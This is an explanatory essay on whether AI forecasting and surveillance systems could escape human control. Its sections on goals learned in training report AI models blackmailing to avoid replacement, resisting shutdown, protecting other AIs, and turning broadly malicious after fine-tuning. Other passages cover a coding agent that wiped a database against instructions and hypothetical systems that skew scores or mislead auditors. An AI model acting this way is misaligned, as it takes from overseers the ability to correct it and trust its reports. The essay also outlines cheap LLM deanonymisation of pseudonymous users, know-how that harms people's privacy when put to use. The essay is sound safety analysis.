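# Could highly capable prediction and monitoring AI become uncontrollable and cause a catastrophe?

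## What is a prediction and monitoring AI, and what would losing control of it mean?

Prediction and monitoring AI is software that estimates what is true or what will happen, or that scans incoming data for people and events its operators want to know about. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, hospitals to notice patients who are getting worse, and police forces to match faces against lists of suspects. Most of the worry about dangerous AI concerns other software that pursues goals and takes actions in the world. Some researchers propose pure predictors as a safer kind of AI because a forecast changes nothing by itself. It is less clear that a predictor stays safe once it has data on almost everything a population does and a government acts on its reports. Whether people could lose control of such a system, and whether that could end in catastrophe, depends a good deal on how we define a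 predictor, control and catastrophe.

### Predictors, monitoring systems, oracles and agents

A predictor is a system that outputs a probability or a forecast about the world, such as an 80% chance that a payment is fraudulent. A monitoring system continuously takes in observations and flags people, events or actions. It usually contains a predictor and a rule for deciding which scores need someone's attention. An oracle is an AI that can answer questions but cannot act in any other way. An agent chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) adds that an AI agent makes plans, adapts over many steps and works with little or no human oversight.

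Real systems combine these gradually. Suppose a government builds a national alert system. In its first year, the system reads camera, phone and payment data and scores people and events by the estimated probability of, say, a violent attack or a large fraud within the week. Officials look at the highest scores each morning. In the second year, the ministry adds a text box where analysts can ask who met whom last Tuesday and what they are likely to do next. Then officials miss an attack that the system had scored highly. Parliament lets the system freeze bank accounts on its own whenever a score passes a threshold, and a year later lets it dispatch police.

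The alert system started as a predictor inside a monitoring system, gained the functions of an oracle, and ended up with powers that people normally associate with agents. Nobody set out to build an agent, and the model that computes the scores could have stayed the same throughout. Whether the final version is an agent depends on whether it chooses its actions. It clearly does if it compares freezing, arresting and waiting, and picks whichever it predicts will prevent the most attacks, but not if it follows a fixed rule to freeze every account that scores above 90. Many designs fall between these two cases.

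### What a pure predictor would lack

LawZero, a research organisation trying to build a highly intelligent AI with no goals of its own, has proposed one way to measure the in-between cases. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and treats each as a matter of degree.

On this account, intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently. Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.

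Goal-directedness takes more care than the other two, as an example from Fornasiere and colleagues shows. They consider a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, trained by log likelihood, which rewards it for assigning high probability to what actually happened. They do not count this program as goal-directed, because it has only learned from observations. But if one class gets double weight in training, the program has, on their account, acquired a preference.

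Let *p* be the true chance that a person commits an attack, and let the alert system's training rule count attacks *w* times as heavily as non-attacks. The score that does best under this rule is *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*). This equals *p* when *w* is 1, but when *w* is 2, a true chance of one in three gets a score of one in two. This is a very minimal sort of preference, since the program plans nothing and its scores are only biased towards alarm. But a cautious engineer might well raise *w* without thinking of it as giving the system a preference.

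A pure predictor, then, would have great intelligence, no goal-directedness, and few affordances beyond displaying a number. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. An intelligent system with goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances. If it has vast affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

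A system that lacks goals or affordances can gain them later. A language model that has only learned to model human text has no goals on this account, but developers can easily add them through further training, or through software that feeds the model's outputs to other tools. Affordances depend on the system's surroundings as much as on its program. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. In the alert system, a data link to the banks is an affordance, and the right to use it without an official's signature is a permission. People who obey the system's output are also affordances. If every station commander sends a car whenever a score passes 90, the system can dispatch police long before parliament authorises it to.

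### What losing control would mean

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss the subject at length rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The alert system takes over that loop in stages. It starts with the sensing, then its scores gradually replace officials' judgement, and eventually it intervenes as well.

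Chin and colleagues also point out that control comes at different levels. A minister who cannot explain any single score has lost control of the details, but she may still have the more important power to close the whole programme.

The most widely shared definitions concern that higher level. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes scenarios in which advanced AI systems, "such as AGI", come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) The 2026 edition keeps the definition but drops the mention of AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems that operate outside anyone's control,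 where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this wording in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Stix and colleagues had found the report's previous edition unclear on whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but ruinous, and the new wording includes them.

Based on what these have in common, we can define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer direct, limit or stop a system and have no clear way to regain that ability. This includes cases where regaining control is possible but so expensive that no government would do it.

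The Singapore documents and the *International AI Safety Report* are mainly about general-purpose AI, which can perform or adapt to a wide range of tasks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and a fraud detector would be excluded too. This literature applies to the alert system only as the system takes on a wider range of tasks, or if its makers build it on a general-purpose model.

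Loss of control is active if the system resists the people who try to direct or stop it, and passive if those people gave control away. It would be active if, for example, the alert system learned to lower its scores for people who would vote to keep it running, and to show auditors a misleadingly low error rate. It would be passive if the system never resisted anything, but after ten years the ministry had dismissed its investigators, the banks had dropped their own fraud checks, and nobody could explain how a given score arose. Officials could still switch the system off, but they would be afraid to. Gruetzemacher describes much the same condition under the heading of accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose skills and can no longer decide together to shut it off.

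The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds that people can lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and that people might also release highly autonomous systems on purpose.

Most attempts to measure the risk deal with active loss of control, where motive matters a great deal. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score models by multiplying measures of misaligned motive, capability to do harm, and success at evading monitoring. A system with no misaligned motive, such as a true pure predictor, would therefore score zero however capable it was. People could still lose control of it passively, because passive loss of control requires no motive in the machine.

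A review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, is similarly limited in scope. It leaves out passive and delegated routes to loss of control, which is a large omission for a system like the alert system. From 19 empirical studies, they judge active loss of control to be "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Their evidence comes from models available up to mid-2025.

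### What does not count

Several lesser problems are easy to confuse with loss of control, including reliability failures and malicious use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers in separate sections.

If the alert system confuses two women with the same name and freezes the wrong account, it has made an error. A clerk unfreezes the account and the engineers fix the matching rule. If a police officer uses the system to track his ex-wife, that is misuse. The system is doing what its user wants, and the remedy is to deal with the user.

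A single unauthorised action comes closer to loss of control. Stix and colleagues cite a coding AI that wiped an entire production database although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. They argue that this meets the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not meet the definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, because regaining control was simple. The stricter definition is more useful here. If an AI freezes ten thousand accounts against its instructions, but the freeze ends as soon as an engineer shuts the AI down, people were still in control, though the episode may be good evidence that they will not always be. Huang and colleagues likewise reserve the term for systems that operate durably beyond effective human control, rather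 than systems that merely fail.

### How bad is catastrophic?

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to govern itself, which is far worse than a national emergency. Stix and colleagues sort events into deviation (some harm, fairly easy to contain), bounded loss of control (great damage that can be contained with difficulty) and strict loss of control (maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction). They set the lower end of national-level harm at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a figure adapted from a United States government risk assessment. The alert system could exceed that within a week. Wrongly freezing five million accounts would reach the threshold if each freeze cost an average of $280, and although the public would be furious, the country would recover.

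Their evidence is thin at the other end of the scale. In the 130 works they reviewed, they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their harm, and four of those ended in extinction. They also set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain, so none of the 12 covers a permanent surveillance state, which the definition of catastrophe above does include. Gruetzemacher also notes that if people cannot regain control, the result need not be extinction and may be a dystopia that lasts indefinitely.

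A risk factor raises the chance of catastrophe without causing one by itself. For example, the alert system's only harm might be that a generation of officials gets used to acting within minutes on scores nobody can explain. That habit would not kill anyone directly, but it would make the next false alarm about a missile more dangerous.

Loss of control and catastrophe can also occur separately. People might lose control of a system that does little harm, and generals who fully control their warning system might start a war because of a false alarm.

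### The argument for concern

The case that prediction and monitoring AI could become uncontrollable and cause a catastrophe rests on five premises.

1. The ability to predict and watch becomes very broad. The alert system goes from fraud and violence in one city to most of what most people do, and its forecasts are good enough to act on.
2. This ability confers power. Whoever knows in advance who will protest, default or defect can move first.
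3. People delegate authority to the system, which is to say they give it power to trigger real consequences. Its scores lead to freezes, arrests or military alerts with little human judgement in between.
4. The designers cannot fully constrain it. They cannot be sure what it has learned, check most of what it reports, or switch it off at a price anyone would pay.
5. The failure can be catastrophic rather than local. A fault reaches everyone who depends on the system at once, and nobody can reverse the result in time.

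A sceptic has five places to object, and the objections would be of quite different kinds. The first premise is about how predictable the world is, the third about how institutions behave, the fourth about engineering. The chain is also weaker than its links. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33% of the time; at 50% each, about 3%. These numbers are only for illustration, and they assume that a catastrophe needs every premise in full, which is not so on all of the routes that might lead there. There are four:

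- Inner goals: a system that its designers trained only to predict acquires goals of its own and shades its reports to serve them.
- Self-affecting predictions: the system's announcements change the events they describe, so that its forecasts steer the world whether or not anyone meant them to.
- Delegation: officials hand over so much authority, and let so many of their own skills lapse, that they cannot take the authority back.
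- Capture by rulers: a government uses the system to escape every check on its own power.

The first route would be active loss of control and the third passive. A self-affecting prediction depends more on people believing it than on the system having formal authority. Capture by rulers barely depends on the fourth premise, since every safeguard the designers built could work as intended while the system served the wrong people. Capture also may not count as loss of control. It does not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording, because a system that obeys a dictator is still under someone's control. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to somebody, so on their view the dictator would have control and the rest of the population would have lost it.

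## How well can AI predict and watch the world, and where are the limits?

The premise that AI will predict and watch very broadly is the easiest of the five premises to test, because predictions can be checked against what happens. On questions about politics, economics and world events over the next few months, the best AI systems of 2026 do about as well as the best human forecasters. AI has also made it cheap to work out who is behind an anonymous account and to search video for unusual behaviour. Both prediction and monitoring are much more limited for individuals than for whole populations.

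### How forecasters keep score

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

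If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so an honest report gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The property holds only if the forecast does not affect the event. No forecaster can remove the remaining error, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for an event with a true chance of 30%.

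The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who had the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that no system can have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about events that have not happened yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are often about one-off political events. A program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

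### AI against the best human forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides its research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked one how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

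In spring 2026, superforecasters still led ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, or roughly a year of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November, but it probably came sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The overall difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be due to luck (p = 0.41).

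There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, two years before the systems did, and the systems answered different questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the systems with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

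The other reason is that contestants see a recent market price for each market question and can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for running so many tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

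No market quotes a price on whether a particular clerk will commit fraud next week, so the national alert system would lack the market prices that improved those models' predictions from near-guesswork to a respectable level.

Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, compares bots with a paid team of Pro Forecasters, and in February it projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. The latest results are close to a tie. Ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

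| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros (0 is a tie) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten, so a government that bought an average bot would not get superforecaster accuracy.

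On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, in under 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars. The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros, because the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. It also covers only four months.

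### Are human forecasters already near the limit?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams using simple automated tools. They argue that such events have high "irreducible error", the *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula above, and that people's forecasting error is already close to that minimum.

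The prediction has held so far. AI has roughly matched humans but not outperformed them, and a team of trained humans still finished slightly ahead in the summer of 2026. But the margin has shrunk from about 20 points to almost nothing in little more than a year, and the results give no sign that AI will stop improving once it reaches the human level.

The best evidence that prediction accuracy has a ceiling near human performance is a 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of football games and film revenues by only 3% to 6%. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that leagues deliberately match teams to keep games uncertain. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, Pro Forecasters improve on blind guessing by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for markets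 in the football data.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become much better at forecasting than top humans. He estimates how much better using analogies with chess and past gains in forecasting, though he admits the estimates are rough. If a market of skilled humans gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, his three hypothetical best-possible AIs would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. Even with the best of these AIs, a government would still be surprised much of the time.

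Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about accuracy, but cost may matter more for a monitoring system. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hiring superforecasters to assess every resident of a country would be too expensive, but an AI that only matched their accuracy could make millions of forecasts that nobody makes now.

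AI has also not yet proved itself on some kinds of question. Before the alert system freezes an account, officials need to know what will happen if it does and if it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder, because a ministry that freezes only the most suspicious accounts will see more crime among their owners than among other account holders, whether or not freezing helps. The institute is studying causal questions with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

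### What AI adds to watching

Much of a monitoring system's work is finding and combining facts that already exist. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen describes how its agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question. For another, the agent followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. A human analyst could do either task, but few offices would pay someone to do both.

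The same savings in labour make people easier to identify. Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that postcode, birth date and sex uniquely identify 87% of Americans, and that four points in space and time identify 95% of people in mobile phone records. Those methods needed structured data. People who wrote under a pseudonym were fairly safe, because identifying them meant reading everything they wrote and following up the clues by hand.

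Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do that reading. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It was wrong about 25 and mostly declined to guess about the rest, so 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

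Another version of the method matches accounts against a fixed list of candidates. It extracts clues from the text, searches for similar profiles, and then uses a model to reason about the best matches. At a precision of 99%, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. The gain came mainly from the reasoning step; without it, the figure was 4.4%. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across different film communities, it linked only 2.8%.

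These rates probably overstate how well the method works. People who link their LinkedIn profile are not trying hard to hide, and in most of the tests every account had a true match somewhere on the list, which makes a guess more likely to be right. But the agent also named 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before release, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. The price is perhaps the most important result. The agent costs $1 to $4 per account, so a ministry could run it on ten million pseudonymous accounts for $10 million to $40 million.

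AI's ability to monitor video is less certain. In an article for the Institute of Current World Affairs, the historian of science Anna Gielas explains how software learns to spot anomalies in camera footage. Engineers train a model on a lot of video from one place until it learns the usual patterns. A crowd near the edge of a railway platform at 7:35 in the morning is normal, but a single person drifting towards the edge at noon is rare, so the software flags that person.

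A rare event isn't necessarily dangerous, and software can also misidentify objects. In October 2025 police in Baltimore drew guns on a teenager, Taki Allen, after surveillance software apparently mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. We can't infer from one case how often such software errs. But there are 4.3 billion cameras in the world, by an industry estimate, so even a very low error rate would produce many such incidents.

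### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Some systems are hard to predict, however much data and intelligence a forecaster has, because they are chaotic, meaning that small differences in their starting state grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a simple example. Each time a pinball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the bumper after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 240 million.

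Better measurement extends a forecast only slightly. If a player could measure the ball's starting position five times more precisely, the forecast would hold for one more bounce. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely would add about four. In general, the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that even an unlimited intelligence could achieve only limited performance on some tasks. Their main example is the weather, where they estimate that detailed simulations are useful for about ten days.

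Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They treat this as an open question because individual neurons can be chaotic without the whole brain being chaotic. They also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day next March, but the average March rainfall is well known.

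*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that these limits exist but argues that they would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. This seems right, because a superintelligence would only need to forecast better than its opponents to have an advantage. A monitoring system also relies less on long forecasts, because it keeps observing. Someone who watches the pinball throughout the game can make a new prediction after every bounce and never has to predict 12 bounces ahead. So while chaos is a strong objection to the idea that a machine could plan decades of history in advance, it is a fairly weak objection to the idea that one could monitor a city by updating its picture every minute.

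### Individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested how well researchers could predict what happens to individual people. The 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each from the child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

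The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families to find out why predictions about them had been wrong. Some of the error could not be reduced with the available data, because decisive events happened after the last survey or concerned things nobody had asked about. The rest was learning error, which arises when a model has too few examples to find the patterns in the data.

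A national alert system would learn from 100 million people instead of a few thousand families, and its information would be days old rather than years old. It still could not foresee a car accident or a future quarrel. Its forecasts would probably be poor a year ahead and best just before an event, such as when someone planning an attack has already bought the materials or booked a van.

### Why accurate detectors fail on rare events

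Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting an attack. The alert system flags 99% of the plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else, which is far better than the studies above would lead us to expect. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 people who aren't plotting, so only about one flag in 100 would be right.

The trouble comes from the base rate *b*, the share of the population who are plotters. If the system catches a share *d* of plotters and wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent people (the false positive rate), the share of flags that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Raising *d* to 100% would catch only ten more plotters and leave the number of false alarms unchanged. For half of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only 990 innocent people, a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundredth of the rate we started with.

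The alert system scores everyone every week, which makes matters worse. If its mistakes fell on people at random each week, then at a 0.1% weekly false-alarm rate it would flag about 5% of the population, or five million innocent people, at least once within a year. If it wrongly flagged the same people every week, the number would stay near 100,000, but those people would be under permanent suspicion.

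A second test could remove most of the false flags if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 980 of the plotters again and only 100 of the innocent people, so nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. Cheap AI makes it affordable to recheck all 101,000 people. But independent errors are hard to achieve, because two models trained on the same police and bank records will tend to flag the same innocent people, such as those who send money to relatives in a war zone.

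Engineers would also find it hard to check whether the system had reached 1 in 100,000, because they would need to know the truth about hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom no one has ever investigated. Arrest figures are a poor substitute, since police will record more crime wherever a program sends them to patrol.

### How much ability the argument needs

A system can accurately predict what a population will do even when it can predict little about most of the people in it. Suppose each of 100 million people has a 2% chance of joining a protest next month, and each decides independently. The expected turnout is two million, and 95% of the time the actual turnout will be within about 3,000 of that. But the system can predict only that any given person will probably stay home.

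People join protests because others do. A little early encouragement can turn a small march into a revolution, so even total turnout can be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems like this, which can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. Aggregate forecasts are therefore least reliable during unrest, when a government would most want them.

The argument for concern doesn't depend on AI reliably forecasting revolutions or individual crimes. Officials might reasonably delegate decisions to a system that was about as accurate as they were and far cheaper, and AI has roughly reached that point on short-range public questions. Even a poor forecast can change events if people believe it. A ruler who wants to break up an opposition mostly needs to know who wrote what and who met whom, and may not mind arresting 100 people to catch one. Tracking another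 country's missile launchers also depends more on observation than on prediction.

Such a system would appeal to a democracy if it could stop nearly every attack while leaving nearly everyone else alone, but that would require much greater ability. If a parliament gave the alert system power over bank accounts in that hope, and the false positive rate was 0.1%, the system would freeze the accounts of about 100,000 innocent people in the first week.

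## Can an AI trained only to predict acquire goals of its own?

The alert system that froze 100,000 innocent people's accounts was reporting its best estimates. A system with goals of its own might instead choose its scores for their effects, and officials would find it hard to tell the difference. Several arguments suggest that this could happen even with a system trained only to predict. Most of the evidence for them comes from chatbots and agents, which have also had other kinds of training. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero argue mathematically that the right kind of training would make a dangerous predictor extremely unlikely, but their argument depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

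### An optimiser inside the predictor

To train a neural network, developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce it. The developers do not write the network's method of making predictions, which can be any computation that happens to predict well.

Some predictions are hard to make without searching for good options. For instance, a network predicting a grandmaster's next move will do better if it can work out which moves are strong. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers what would happen if training produced a network that searches this way to pursue a goal of its own. Developers would not be able to identify the goal from the network's accuracy, because many different goals would lead it to predict well during training.

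Suppose the alert system came to contain a process that tried to keep its recorded errors low. On past data, it could do this only by predicting accurately. After release, it could also do this by giving low scores to skilled plotters whom the police would never catch without an alert, since nobody would record those scores as mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network with a long-term goal that predicted accurately during training only to keep training from changing that goal.

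A network can search for the best chess move when someone asks about chess without preferring that either side win. A lasting goal would also use computation that could otherwise go into predicting. For networks trained purely on prediction, the argument that a dangerous inner optimiser would arise is still theoretical.

### Drives learned from human text

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks or giving answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both stages can produce goals that nobody specified. The model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the text, and learn from the rewards to seek approval.

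In experiments, models have behaved as if they had such goals. In simulations that Anthropic reported in 2025, models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. But these models had been through both stages of training, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether learning to predict text would have been enough to produce this behavior.

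Bengio thinks it contributes a good deal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described experiments on "peer-preservation", in which AIs disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He said that protecting another AI does not obviously help a model earn rewards, but that a human might do the same for someone like themselves. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was more worried about the training that turns models into agents.

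Betley and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of imitation in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, to reproduce computer code with security flaws, without rewarding it for achieving anything. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. This shows that imitating a narrow set of examples can broadly change a model's apparent aims. But GPT-4o had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what training on text prediction alone would do.

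These models may only be playing a character. That would make little difference if the model had an email account, because a character who fears shutdown would send the same emails as a model that really feared it. An alert system trained only on payment records would have no human characters to imitate, but the risk would arise if the ministry built the system on a language model, perhaps to add the text box for analysts.

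### Predicting what a dangerous AI would write

A language model without goals could still produce dangerous output if it predicted the words of someone dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that users might ask for this by accident. Suppose a ministry gives a model the title page of "The Best Counter-Terrorism Plan of 2040" and has it write the rest. The model has to predict who would have written the document. If it predicts that AIs will write most of the good plans by 2040, and that some of those AIs will be hostile, it will sometimes write a hostile AI's plan, including any trap that AI would have hidden in it.

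Asking a predictive model for better work can make it more likely to write as a hostile AI would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts people will write 90% of plans in 2040, safe AIs 9% and hostile AIs 1%. One human plan in 10,000 is brilliant, compared with one in 100 from either kind of AI. If the ministry asks for any plan, the chance that the model writes as a hostile AI is 1%. If it asks for a brilliant one, the chance rises to about 9%, because brilliant plans are much rarer among those written by people.

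This argument is also theoretical. Language models do imitate whatever kind of author the context suggests, but the danger arises only if a model can work out what a more advanced and hostile AI would write. To reduce this risk, Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking models only for work that people could plausibly have done themselves.

The alert system's original job, estimating the chance of an attack on the port this week, avoids the problem because it doesn't require predicting what anyone would write. But an ordinary language model asked for that chance may answer by predicting what a person would say.

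### Separating what people claim from what is true

LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to answer questions about the world directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described it without equations as a system that explains its observations instead of imitating or pleasing people. The 2026 paper specifies how developers would have to train such a predictor and proves a theorem about it.

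The predictor would train on much the same text as current language models, but in a different form. Software would convert most sentences into records of what was said, by which source, and when. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the software would record only that the website made the claim. It would use a plainer form, without a speaker, for measurements, proven theorems, the outputs of computer programs, and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. Bengio and colleagues call this process contextualisation.

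The alert system would record an informant's tip as "informant 12 told police on 3 May that Karim was buying explosives". A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible reasons for each record. For this one, it might propose that the informant owed Karim money. It must always include the possibility that the claim is true, so the predictor has to estimate whether Karim was buying explosives.

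The verified facts serve mainly to teach the predictor to handle the plainer form, which people can then use to ask about subjects with few verified facts. Wiblin thought this might carry over well from mathematics to psychology, or might fail completely. Bengio replied that the predictor would probably fail by being underconfident, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. The 2026 paper assumes that the predictor will understand such questions, an assumption to be tested by experiments. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he said he could not entirely rule out that the hypotheses' meanings would change during training (Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*).

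If contextualisation works, it deals with much of the worry about imitation. The predictor learns that people fear death as a fact about people, and it outputs a probability instead of continuing somebody's speech. This protection depends on how people use the predictor, though. Bengio and colleagues note that one could in principle recover an ordinary language model's word-by-word predictions from a Scientist AI. Anyone who generated text this way would again risk producing what a hostile author would write.

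### A target that leaves no room for preferences

Developers would train the predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after updating some initial beliefs on all the data. The target is *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ), where *y* is the statement, *x* is any context in the question, *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records, and *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data.

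For example, suppose a man sends money to a war zone, and the prior gives a 1% chance that he is funding fighters and a 99% chance that he is supporting relatives. Suppose he then buys a satellite phone, and that this is 20 times as common among people who fund fighters as among people who support relatives. The odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, so the posterior probability that he is funding fighters is about 17%. The calculation doesn't depend on what the police will do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest, meaning calibrated and non-strategic, though it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

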